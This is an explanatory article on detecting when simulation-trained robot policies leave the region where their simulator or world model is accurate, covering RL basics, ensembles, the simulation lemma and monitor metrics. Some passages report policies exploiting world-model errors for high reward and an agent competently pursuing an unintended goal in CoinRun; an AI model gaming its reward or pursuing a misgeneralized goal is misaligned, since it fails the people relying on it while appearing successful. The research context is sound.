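# Detecting when a deployed agent has left the competence region of its simulator or world model

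## Policies trained in simulation and the monitors that watch them

Runtime monitoring of a learned controller means checking, while a robot or other automatic system operates, whether its training covered its present situation. This is needed because engineers often train such systems in computer simulations that match the real world only in part. A simulation's *competence region* is the set of situations in which it is accurate enough for behaviour learned in it to work as intended. A system that leaves this region may keep operating as usual. A *monitor* is a second program that runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when there are signs that the system has left the region. The hard case is *genuine novelty*, a change that the designers did not anticipate and their data did not cover.

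### Learning by trial and error

An *agent* is a system that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. A *transition* is one such move from a state, through an action, to the next state. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action from the state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network.

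*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for monitors, describes the state of a simulated moon lander with eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of turning, and one for each of the two legs, showing whether it touches the ground. The four actions are to fire the left, main or right engine, or to do nothing.

What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

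$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A faster route to the same goal therefore scores higher.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high expected return when nobody supplies the right actions in advance. The agent tries things, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever paid. In Q-learning, for instance, the algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each transition it corrects the estimate by a small fraction $\eta$ of the gap between the old value and what the latest step suggests:

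$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The policy is then to take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network's weights directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. Both need *exploration*, which means the agent has to take some actions whose results are still unknown, often by acting at random a small part of the time. Both also need a lot of experience; Mittag and colleagues, for example, trained their lander for 210,000 steps.

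### Moving the mistakes into a simulator

Unlike a lander in a game, a physical robot can't crash 1,000 times without consequence. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) note in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that running a partly trained agent in the physical world is often unsafe. The usual solution is to train the agent in a hand-built simulator, for which programmers write the equations of motion and set the masses, friction and motor strength.

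Those numbers are never quite right, and roboticists call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the numbers during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of them. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes how a legged robot can fail when the range is wrong too. If the simulated friction is too high, the robot learns a gait that needs more traction than the real floor provides. If the simulated payload is too heavy, the robot holds its body too high and tips over. Tests in the simulator don't reveal either fault, because the robot can walk under the simulated conditions.

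The alternative to writing the physics by hand is to learn it. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Murphy's account breaks it into parts:

- An *encoder* $E$ compresses each observation $o$, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers.
- The *latent state* $z$ is the model's running internal description of the situation, built from the observations and actions so far.
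- A *dynamics predictor* $P$ takes the latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state.

While the agent acts in the world, each new observation corrects the prediction, through an update function $U$:

$$z_{t+1} = U\big(P(z_t, a_t),\, E(o_{t+1})\big)$$

Many world models have a decoder, which turns latent states back into images. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, notes that the decoder helps train the model and lets people inspect its predictions, but that the policy can learn without it.

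To train a policy, engineers drop the correction and run the dynamics predictor on its own output, step after step. The policy practises on the imagined sequence, called a *rollout*. This works in some demanding settings. Hafner and colleagues' agent, Dreamer 4, learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

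In a learned simulator's rollouts, each prediction becomes the next input, so small errors can grow. Hand-built simulators share this weakness only in part. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured it on a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Models trained to predict a single step were slightly more accurate than the published recipe one step ahead, but their error was 2.6 times as large after two seconds, the length of the rollouts the policy trains on. Falls in these rollouts are also predicted, and whatever a separate network labels as a fall counts as one. Singh trained many simulators from scratch, and the policies trained in them either fell or stood still in an independent physics model.

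A policy can also exploit the model's errors. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) subtracted a penalty for uncertain predictions from the reward. When they set the penalty low, the policies got high rewards in the world model but failed badly on the true dynamics, colliding or not walking at all. Reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior scores well, whether the score comes from real skill or from a mistake in the model. So a high return in training is weak evidence that the policy will work outside the model.

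### Why the policy gives no warning

Nothing in a policy's construction makes it falter visibly in a strange situation. A neural network is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The lander's network takes in eight numbers and returns a choice of engine, whatever the numbers are. It has no output for "outside the training data" unless somebody adds one.

The problem has been studied most in image classifiers, which output a probability for each possible label. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. On average, the network assigned 91% probability to the digit it rated most likely.

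*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that high confidence far from the training data is a general property of networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input. When almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in a single region, where the score of label $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$ for some fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The top label's lead over the others therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, pushes that label's probability towards 100%.

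The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The theorem is about classifiers, but its argument carries over to a ReLU policy that picks among a few actions through a softmax, because such a policy has the same mathematical form.

Simulation-trained policies can perform poorly on physical robots. In *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021) ran one on a wheeled robot in a cluttered office. It failed on both test routes, reversing erratically in surroundings unlike its training arenas. A second policy, for a robot arm, reached 78.6% of its goals when some of them lay outside the part of the workspace used in training, while a hand-written controller reached 98.2%.

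### A cart on a wet floor

Suppose a warehouse cart learns to move in a simulator whose builders assumed dry floors. The simulator predicts that a certain push will move the cart at 2.0 m/s, but on a wet floor the same push moves it at 3.0 m/s.

Suppose the cart senses only its position and speed. Before the push it stands still, exactly as it did in training, so the policy receives a familiar input and outputs the usual push command. Afterwards the cart measures a speed of 3.0 m/s. That speed may also be familiar, since harder pushes on a dry floor would have produced it, but it never followed this push in training. The policy then brakes as it learned to. At 3.0 m/s the cart has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it has at 2.0 m/s, so with the same braking force it needs 2.25 times the distance to stop, and a wet floor will probably reduce the braking force too.

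### The monitor as a loop

At every step, the cart's monitor reads the latest observation and action and computes a *score* that should be low in normal operation and high when something has changed. If the score exceeds a *threshold*, the monitor raises an alarm and a *fallback* takes over. Otherwise, the policy's action goes through.

Here the score could be the gap between predicted and measured speed, which is 1.0 m/s on the wet floor. That gap triggers the alarm if the threshold is 0.5 m/s but not if it is 1.2 m/s. Other monitors score how unusual an observation is, or how much several models disagree about what happens next.

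*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives the general form. Write $\tau_t$ for everything observed and done up to time $t$, $s(\tau_t)$ for the score and $\delta$ for the threshold. The alarm comes at

$$T_\delta = \inf\{\,t : s(\tau_t) > \delta\,\},$$

the first moment at which the score exceeds the threshold, or never, in which case $T_\delta = \infty$. The score can draw on the whole history. The monitors that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares mostly add up a score from each step and test the running total, so that a long series of small oddities can set off the alarm as well as one large one.

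The fallback may be to stop, to switch to a simpler backup controller, or to hand control to a human supervisor. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) had the last option in mind when they proposed detecting unfamiliar states to prevent silent failures, in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. None of these fallbacks is inherently safe. For example, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) considers a drone whose fallback is to land immediately, which is unsafe above trees or a road.

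### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can raise a *false alarm* when conditions are normal, or it can *miss* a real change. Suppose engineers run the cart 1,000 times on dry floors and 50 times on wet ones, and the alarm sounds in 20 of the dry runs and 40 of the wet ones. The *false-alarm rate* is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The *detection rate* is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the monitor has missed the other 20% of wet runs.

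Accuracy would be a bad summary because a monitor that never sounds would be right in 1,000 of the 1,050 runs, about 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also warn that when one class is far more common, a detector can achieve high accuracy by always guessing that class. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so the monitor catches more wet floors but also interrupts more dry runs.

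A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per run or per step. *Progress Probes $P^2$* counts whole runs, so a successful run is a false alarm if the monitor fires at any time during it. Other tests count single steps, which makes false alarms seem much rarer than they are in practice. A robot that acts 50 times a second, with false alarms on 0.1% of its steps, will average one every 20 seconds.

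A monitor's speed also matters, and is measured by the *detection delay*, the time between a change becoming observable and the alarm. If the cart's monitor takes half a second, the cart travels 1.5 m before the alarm. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of whether alarms are worth acting on, argues that a useful alarm has to come while an effective intervention is still possible, which depends as much on the fallback as on the monitor. Average delays need careful reading. Mittag and colleagues, for example, treat a run with no alarm as if the alarm had come at the last step, so their average mixes slow detections with misses.

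Researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without first choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If three wet runs score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, and three dry runs score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the wet run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

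The digit classifier's confidence was meaningless as a probability, since it gave random noise 91% confidence. But it usually gave real digits even higher confidence, so the score was still useful for separating digits from noise, with an AUROC of 0.90.

But a detector with a good AUROC can still be a poor alarm, because AUROC doesn't measure whether anyone can find the right threshold beforehand or how soon the score will cross it. AUROC also depends on which normal cases are used in the comparison. One detector that Mittag and colleagues tested looked strong at first because its scores differed between early and late steps even in undisturbed runs. When they compared disturbed and undisturbed runs at the same time steps, its AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance. The best of their eight detectors averaged 0.874.

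Normal runs alone can supply only the false-alarm rate. Measuring the detection rate, the delay and the AUROC requires abnormal cases, which somebody has to collect or invent. Mittag and colleagues invented nine kinds of fault. One of them multiplies every change of state by a constant to imitate altered mass or friction, and the cart's wet floor would be a fault of this kind with a factor of 1.5. No test set exists for changes that nobody has thought of, so any figure for how well a monitor would catch them is an extrapolation from known changes.

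## What it means to leave the competence region

The cart on the wet floor got into trouble although everything it sensed before the push was familiar. Suppose the cart also has a camera, and someone repaints the warehouse walls. Its images are now unlike any in the training data, but it drives as well as before. Both situations are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning they don't come from the distribution that produced the training data. The label doesn't distinguish between three questions: whether the training data covered the situation, whether the model predicts it accurately, and whether the policy performs well in it.

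### Three regions

What happens next depends on the action as well as the state, so coverage and accuracy are properties of pairs $(s,a)$.

The *covered region* contains the pairs that the training data represent well. If $d(s,a)$ is the density of the training data around a pair and $c$ is some minimum, it is

$$C = \{(s,a) : d(s,a) \ge c\}.$$

The *accurate region* contains the pairs for which the model's predictions are nearly right. Write $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for the true probabilities of the next state and $\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for the model's. The *total variation distance* $D_{TV}$ between them is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. It is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For a tolerance $\alpha$,

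$$A_\alpha = \{(s,a) : D_{TV}(\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \alpha\}.$$

The *performance region* contains the states from which the policy does as well as its designers intended. If $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in the real world, and $v(s)$ is the return the designers require,

$$B = \{s : V^\pi(s) \ge v(s)\}.$$

A simulator is accurate enough wherever the policy still performs as intended despite the simulator's errors, so the competence region has no error tolerance fixed in advance. Ideally, a monitor should therefore detect a loss of performance, using coverage and accuracy as evidence of that loss.

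Coverage is the vaguest of the three. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened an image classifier's test photographs step by step. The network labelled 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. There is no step at which the photographs plainly stop resembling the training data. Coverage also differs from performance. A monitor that rejected every photograph at double brightness would discard mostly correct answers, and one that accepted every original would let through the 6.3% that the network got wrong. Guérin and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error and that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

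Coverage by the training data is often a good stand-in for competence. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports that a world model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 simulated control tasks, had errors concentrated where data were thin. Its encoder and decoder reproduced images with a score of 38.3 decibels on tasks from the training set and 17.3 on unseen ones, where 10 decibels more means a tenth of the squared error. But an off-the-shelf encoder and decoder, trained on a far larger general collection, scored about 36.5 on both. So a model can be accurate on tasks that its training data did not include, if those data were broad enough. Hand-written physics can do this too, since the equations of motion also hold for loads that nobody has tried. Conversely, the data thoroughly covered a push from standstill, but the prediction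 for it is wrong now that the floor is wet.

Model accuracy and policy performance don't imply each other either. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static mispredicts what the camera will see, but it still predicts every policy's return exactly, because the static has no effect on reward. Conversely, a policy can perform badly even with a perfect model if its training stopped too early.

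Nobody can compute the accurate region during deployment, because $P$ is unknown. In *MOReL*, a method for learning policies from recorded data, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) therefore call a pair "known" only if they can guarantee that the model's error on it is at most $\alpha$. They point out that the model may well be accurate on some pairs that fail this test. During training, any unknown pair sends the agent to a halt state with a large penalty, so the policy learns to avoid unknown pairs.

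### How much accuracy performance needs

An accurate model does limit how far a policy can fall short of its return in training. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, puts a number on this. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{max}$ and that the model's error is at most $e$ in total variation for every pair. Then the return of any policy in the real world, $V(s)$, and its return in the model, $\hat V(s)$, satisfy

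$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The usual proof, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, review, rests on the fact that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The immediate rewards are the same in both worlds, so they cancel. With $P$ and $\hat P$ standing for the probabilities under the policy's action in $s$,

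$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\,[V(s') - \hat V(s')] \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} [P(s') - \hat P(s')]\,\hat V(s').$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ at any state. The term with $V(s') - \hat V(s')$ is then at most $\gamma\Delta$. In the other term the model misplaces at most a share $e$ of the probability, and this can change the expected return by at most $e$ times the full range of returns, $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

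$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\, e\, R_{max}}{1-\gamma},$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is there because a single error can affect all later rewards, and the other because the model can err again at every step.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 0.001$ and $R_{max} = 1$, the highest possible return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and the bound is $0.99 \times 0.001 / 0.01^2 = 9.9$. An error of 0.001 per step can therefore reduce the return by almost a tenth of its maximum.

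Losses of nearly this size can really occur. Imagine a robot that earns 1 per step while it stands, in a simulator where it never falls. If the real robot has a 0.1% chance per step of falling over for good, its return is about 91 instead of 100. Lobel and Parr proved that nothing worse is possible at this level of error. The exact limit, for a model with correct rewards, is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

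which is 9.0 here. The older bound is looser because it lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, even when none is left to misplace. At $e = 0.02$ it permits a gap of 198 out of a possible 100, while the exact limit is 66.

These figures compare one policy's performance in the model and in the real world. Engineers usually pick the policy that scores best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the gap, because the chosen policy may score too high in the model and a better one too low.

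The lemma makes the strong assumption that the error is small at every pair. Dann and colleagues prove a version that needs only a small average error over the pairs that the policy visits in the real world. Accuracy on the training data doesn't guarantee this, because a model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about one crucial transition that the policy makes repeatedly.

Total variation is also a crude measure of error in physical quantities. If the cart's model predicts exactly 2.0 m/s, its total variation error is 1, the maximum, whether the true speed is 3.0 m/s or 2.001 m/s. Dann and colleagues often prefer the Wasserstein distance for continuous states, because it measures both how much probability has to move and how far. The Wasserstein errors in this example are 1.0 m/s and 0.001 m/s.

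### Unfamiliar states and changed dynamics

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of departure. In a *state-based* departure, the agent reaches a state it rarely or never met in training, such as a moon lander falling faster than it ever does under its policy. In an *environment-based* departure, the states and actions are familiar but lead to different next states, for instance because gravity has changed.

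A state-based departure takes the agent out of the covered region, where the model may or may not be accurate. In an environment-based departure, the agent can stay inside the covered region while $P$ itself changes, so the region where the model is accurate shrinks. The change can be slow. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone whose motors wear out until a learned model of its flight is dangerously wrong. One kind of departure can also lead to the other, as when a cart slips for long enough to end up somewhere it never went in training.

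The distinction matters because a monitor that detects one kind well can fail on the other. Prashant and colleagues tested a detector, similar to one proposed by Sedlmeier and colleagues, that measures uncertainty in the policy's estimate of its return. On a simulated four-legged robot, its AUROC was 0.877 for rarely visited states but 0.376, worse than random scoring, when the strength of the robot's motors was changed. On the moon lander, the corresponding figures were 0.850 and 0.583. The return estimate came from the training environment, so its uncertainty stays low in familiar states even when the motors behave differently. Detectors that estimate the transitions themselves are better suited to detecting such changes.

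Prashant and colleagues also count a state as a state-based departure when its outcome is so random that the action hardly matters. This stretches the idea of a departure, because such a state can lie well inside the region where the model is accurate. For example, a model that gives even odds for a coin toss makes no error.

### Four test cases

The following cases separate the regions, and each calls for a different report from the monitor.

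| Case | Covered? | Model accurate? | Policy performs? | What the monitor should report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted wall | No | Yes, about motion | Yes | No alarm, at most a note for the engineers |
| Wet floor that looks dry | Yes | No | No | An alarm at the first wrong prediction |
| Known state, untried action | The state is, the pair isn't | Uncertain | Uncertain | A warning before the agent acts |
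| Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal | In most respects | Yes | No | That the agent isn't doing its task |

A repainted wall will raise a score based on unfamiliar images. Stopping the cart would be a false alarm if its encoder still represents the wall correctly, but the same paint would be dangerous if the encoder turned the wall into an open aisle. Hansen and Wang describe a similar error with an unseen maze, where an encoder's reconstruction can show the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze from the training data. Detecting that an image is new doesn't show whether the encoder has made such an error.

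Before the push, no score computed from position and speed can show that the floor is wet, because those inputs are the same on wet and dry floors. Even the best possible monitor can raise an alarm only at the first measurement after the push, and whether that is soon enough depends on how much room the cart has left.

A learned model can be wrong about what an unusual action does even in a state it has seen thousands of times. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that world models trained on expert demonstrations tend to ignore the commanded action and show a plausible success whatever the robot does. If experts always take the same action in a given state, a model can predict the next state perfectly without using the action. Bateman and colleagues prove that the benefit a model gets from the action can't exceed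 the *conditional mutual information* $I(A; S' \mid S)$, which measures how much the action $A$ reveals about the next state $S'$ once the state $S$ is known, and which is zero when the experts' action in each state never varies.

Adding more of the same data is therefore an inefficient fix. In a simulated manipulation task, 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes collected to show the effects of varied actions improved the model's response to commands as much as 300,000 expert episodes did. Hansen and Wang check whether a model uses its actions by shuffling them among the test examples and measuring how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring its actions. On unseen tasks, their original model's error rose by only 12%.

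At deployment, a policy trained in such a model may take a reckless action because it learned that the action was safe. A monitor that checks only observations will classify the state as familiar. One that also checks the chosen action can give a warning before the agent acts, which is impossible in the wet floor case.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. In a maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a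 yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs.

To distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded trajectory $\tau$. It came either from an agent pursuing some reward, with probability $p_{agt}(\tau)$, or from an unoptimised policy, with probability $p_{dev}(\tau)$. If the intended reward is low but $p_{agt}(\tau)$ is larger than $p_{dev}(\tau)$ on average, the agent is competently doing the wrong thing.

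A novelty signal may not detect this failure. The coin, the enemies and the obstacles all appeared in training, and the game's physics is unchanged, so a world model's predictions would stay correct. The coin's position is new, but every new level also has a new layout, and the agent handles most of those levels well. To catch the failure, a monitor has to measure the intended result, such as whether the agent collects coins.

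A better simulator doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when an agent plans with a biased notion of reward, a more accurate world model could make matters worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in 2% of Langosco and colleagues' training levels greatly reduced the problem, but somebody has to know that the coin's position needs varying. In grid-world experiments, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that ordinary domain randomisation still produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of what is achievable was more robust, though not in every case.

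### Judging novelty by its effect on the whole system

Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should ask how unfamiliar data affect the robot as a whole, not just one network's accuracy. Their example is a delivery drone whose camera system fails to recognise objects that were missing from its training data. Failing to recognise an unusual bird far away probably has no consequences, but failing to recognise a nearby tree may cause a crash. The network makes the same kind of error in both cases, so a monitor that checks only the network would treat them alike.

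The same reasoning applies over time. A drone can tolerate an occasional missed detection, but at high speed a single one may leave no room to steer away, and night flying can produce a long run of them. Other parts of the system can also make up for a weak component, for example when another sensor detects the tree. On this view, the cart's extra 1.0 m/s is an emergency beside a shelf but not in an empty hall.

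This is the right standard for judging a monitor afterwards, but it is much harder to apply in advance. To dismiss the bird as harmless, the drone has to identify it and determine that it is far away, and the component that should do this is the one that has failed. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that engineers generally can't list everything in the environment that affects a learned component, so proofs of safety need restrictive assumptions. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023) faces the same difficulty with classifiers. It aims to reject only those unfamiliar inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, but it can't measure competence in a new setting without data from that setting, so it relies on substitute scores.

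A detector can measure the harm from a change directly. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) train a policy with a guaranteed bound on its average performance in environments like those it trained in, and treat a violation of the bound as evidence that the environment has changed. If such a bound allowed crashes in at most 10% of independent trials, three crashes in three trials would have a probability of at most 0.1%. The method ignores harmless changes such as repainted walls, and Farid and colleagues needed only a handful of trials to detect a harmful one, but in the example above the evidence consists of three crashes.

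Any rule that predicts harm from an unfamiliar input is based on past cases, so it may fail when the change is of a new kind. Engineers must then either wait for performance to fall or respond to every unfamiliar input. They can wait when failures do little damage, as with a robot arm that drops soft toys. With a drone above a busy road, a failure could injure someone, so they have to respond to unfamiliarity itself and accept some alarms over harmless things such as distant birds.

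## Disagreement between models as a sign of ignorance

A common way to measure unfamiliarity is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. The models should nearly agree where the data determine the answer, but they often differ elsewhere, because there each prediction depends on chance details of the model's training. The spread among the predictions is called the *ensemble disagreement*. A monitor can compute it before the agent acts, because the calculation doesn't require observing the outcome.

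### Two kinds of uncertainty

More data would reduce *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness in the world. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of predicting how far cars travel on a highway in a given time. If the records leave out the cars' speeds, the distances look random no matter how many cars are recorded, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the records include speed but every car so far drove equally fast, the uncertainty is epistemic, because recording some slower and faster cars would reveal how speed affects distance.

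A monitor needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. On gravel, the same push might leave a cart moving at anything from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s. A model trained on thousands of such pushes can predict that range correctly, so an alarm would be a false alarm even though the outcome is uncertain.

### Building an ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe. For the cart, it works as follows:

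1. Build a network that takes the state and action $x$ and outputs two numbers, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Together they describe a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over the next speed.
2. For each recorded speed $y$, adjust the weights to reduce
$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$
3. Train further networks in the same way, each with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five in total.
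4. Treat the five bell curves as one equally weighted mixture.

The first term of the loss penalises large predicted variance, and the second penalises errors, most heavily when that variance is small. Their sum is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error, so the network learns how noisy an outcome is without needing labels for the noise.

Each network trains on the full data. The older *bootstrap* method instead trains each network on a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse.

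Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) introduces *Monte Carlo dropout*, which gets a spread of predictions from a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this when the network is in use, passing the same input through it many times and taking the variance of the outputs. The paper shows that this approximates Bayesian inference, which represents the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data as a probability distribution over the network's weights.

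### Separating noise from disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ models, and model $m$ predicts mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. Pick a model at random and draw an outcome $Y$ from its bell curve. Since a variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, the expected value of $Y^2$ under model $m$ is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging over the models and subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives

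$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \bar\mu^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

This is the *law of total variance*. The first term is the average noise the models predict, and the second is the variance of their means, one measure of disagreement. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) uses the sum of both, so that a planner's forecasts widen where the models disagree.

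Suppose five models predict a cart's speed after a push. In a familiar state, their predicted means are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 m/s, with a variance of 0.004. In a state where the cart has never tried this push, they are 1.0, 2.5, 3.0, 0.5 and 3.0 m/s. The average is 2.0 m/s in both cases, but the variance in the untried state is 1.1, or 275 times as large.

Total variance also includes the noise that each model predicts. If every model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s on familiar ground, the total is 0.01 from noise plus 0.004 from disagreement, or 0.014. If the means are the same on gravel but each model predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the total is 0.254, about 18 times as large, although the models disagree no more than before. A monitor that scored total variance would raise false alarms on gravel.

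The variance of the models' mean predictions misses disagreement about noise, so two models with the same mean but very different noise levels count as agreeing. To compare the full predicted distributions, one can subtract their average entropy, a measure of spread, from the entropy of their mixture. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with Shannon entropy, this difference is the information the next observation is expected to give about which model is right.

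No exact formula exists for the Shannon entropy of a mixture of Gaussians. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) therefore used the quadratic Rényi entropy, $H_2(p) = -\log \int p(y)^2\,dy$, which does have one. The result is the *Jensen-Rényi divergence*:

$$\mathrm{JRD} = H_2\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H_2(p_m).$$

If all models predict the same curve, the two terms are equal and the divergence is zero, however wide the curve is. That is how it removes aleatoric spread. When the models predict a single quantity with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it simplifies to

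$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\log\Big[\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{c} \exp\Big(-\frac{(\mu_b-\mu_c)^2}{4\sigma^2}\Big)\Big].$$

The cart's models score 0.17 on familiar ground and 1.27 in the untried state. With five models, the score approaches its maximum of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ when no two curves overlap. On gravel, the models score only 0.008.

The divergence measures gaps relative to the predicted noise, so it can exaggerate small differences between models that predict almost no noise. If the predicted noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s, the familiar predictions would score 0.82, although they all lie within 0.2 m/s of each other. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) accepts a prediction only if the divergence is below a threshold. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the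 same measure in a safety filter for latent world models.

### Why the models diverge, and why they may not

Training penalises a network only for its errors on the recorded data. Where the data are dense, every network that fits them must give nearly the same answers. In a gap, many curves fit the data equally well, and the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one a network learns. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite an older result that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the data. If ensembles followed that rule exactly, disagreement between their members would measure coverage directly.

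An ensemble's training loss does not usually reward disagreement, and its networks share their data, their architecture and usually their training method, so they can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. For example, ReLU networks are linear far from the data. If five of them have the same slope at the edge of the data, they may agree far beyond it.

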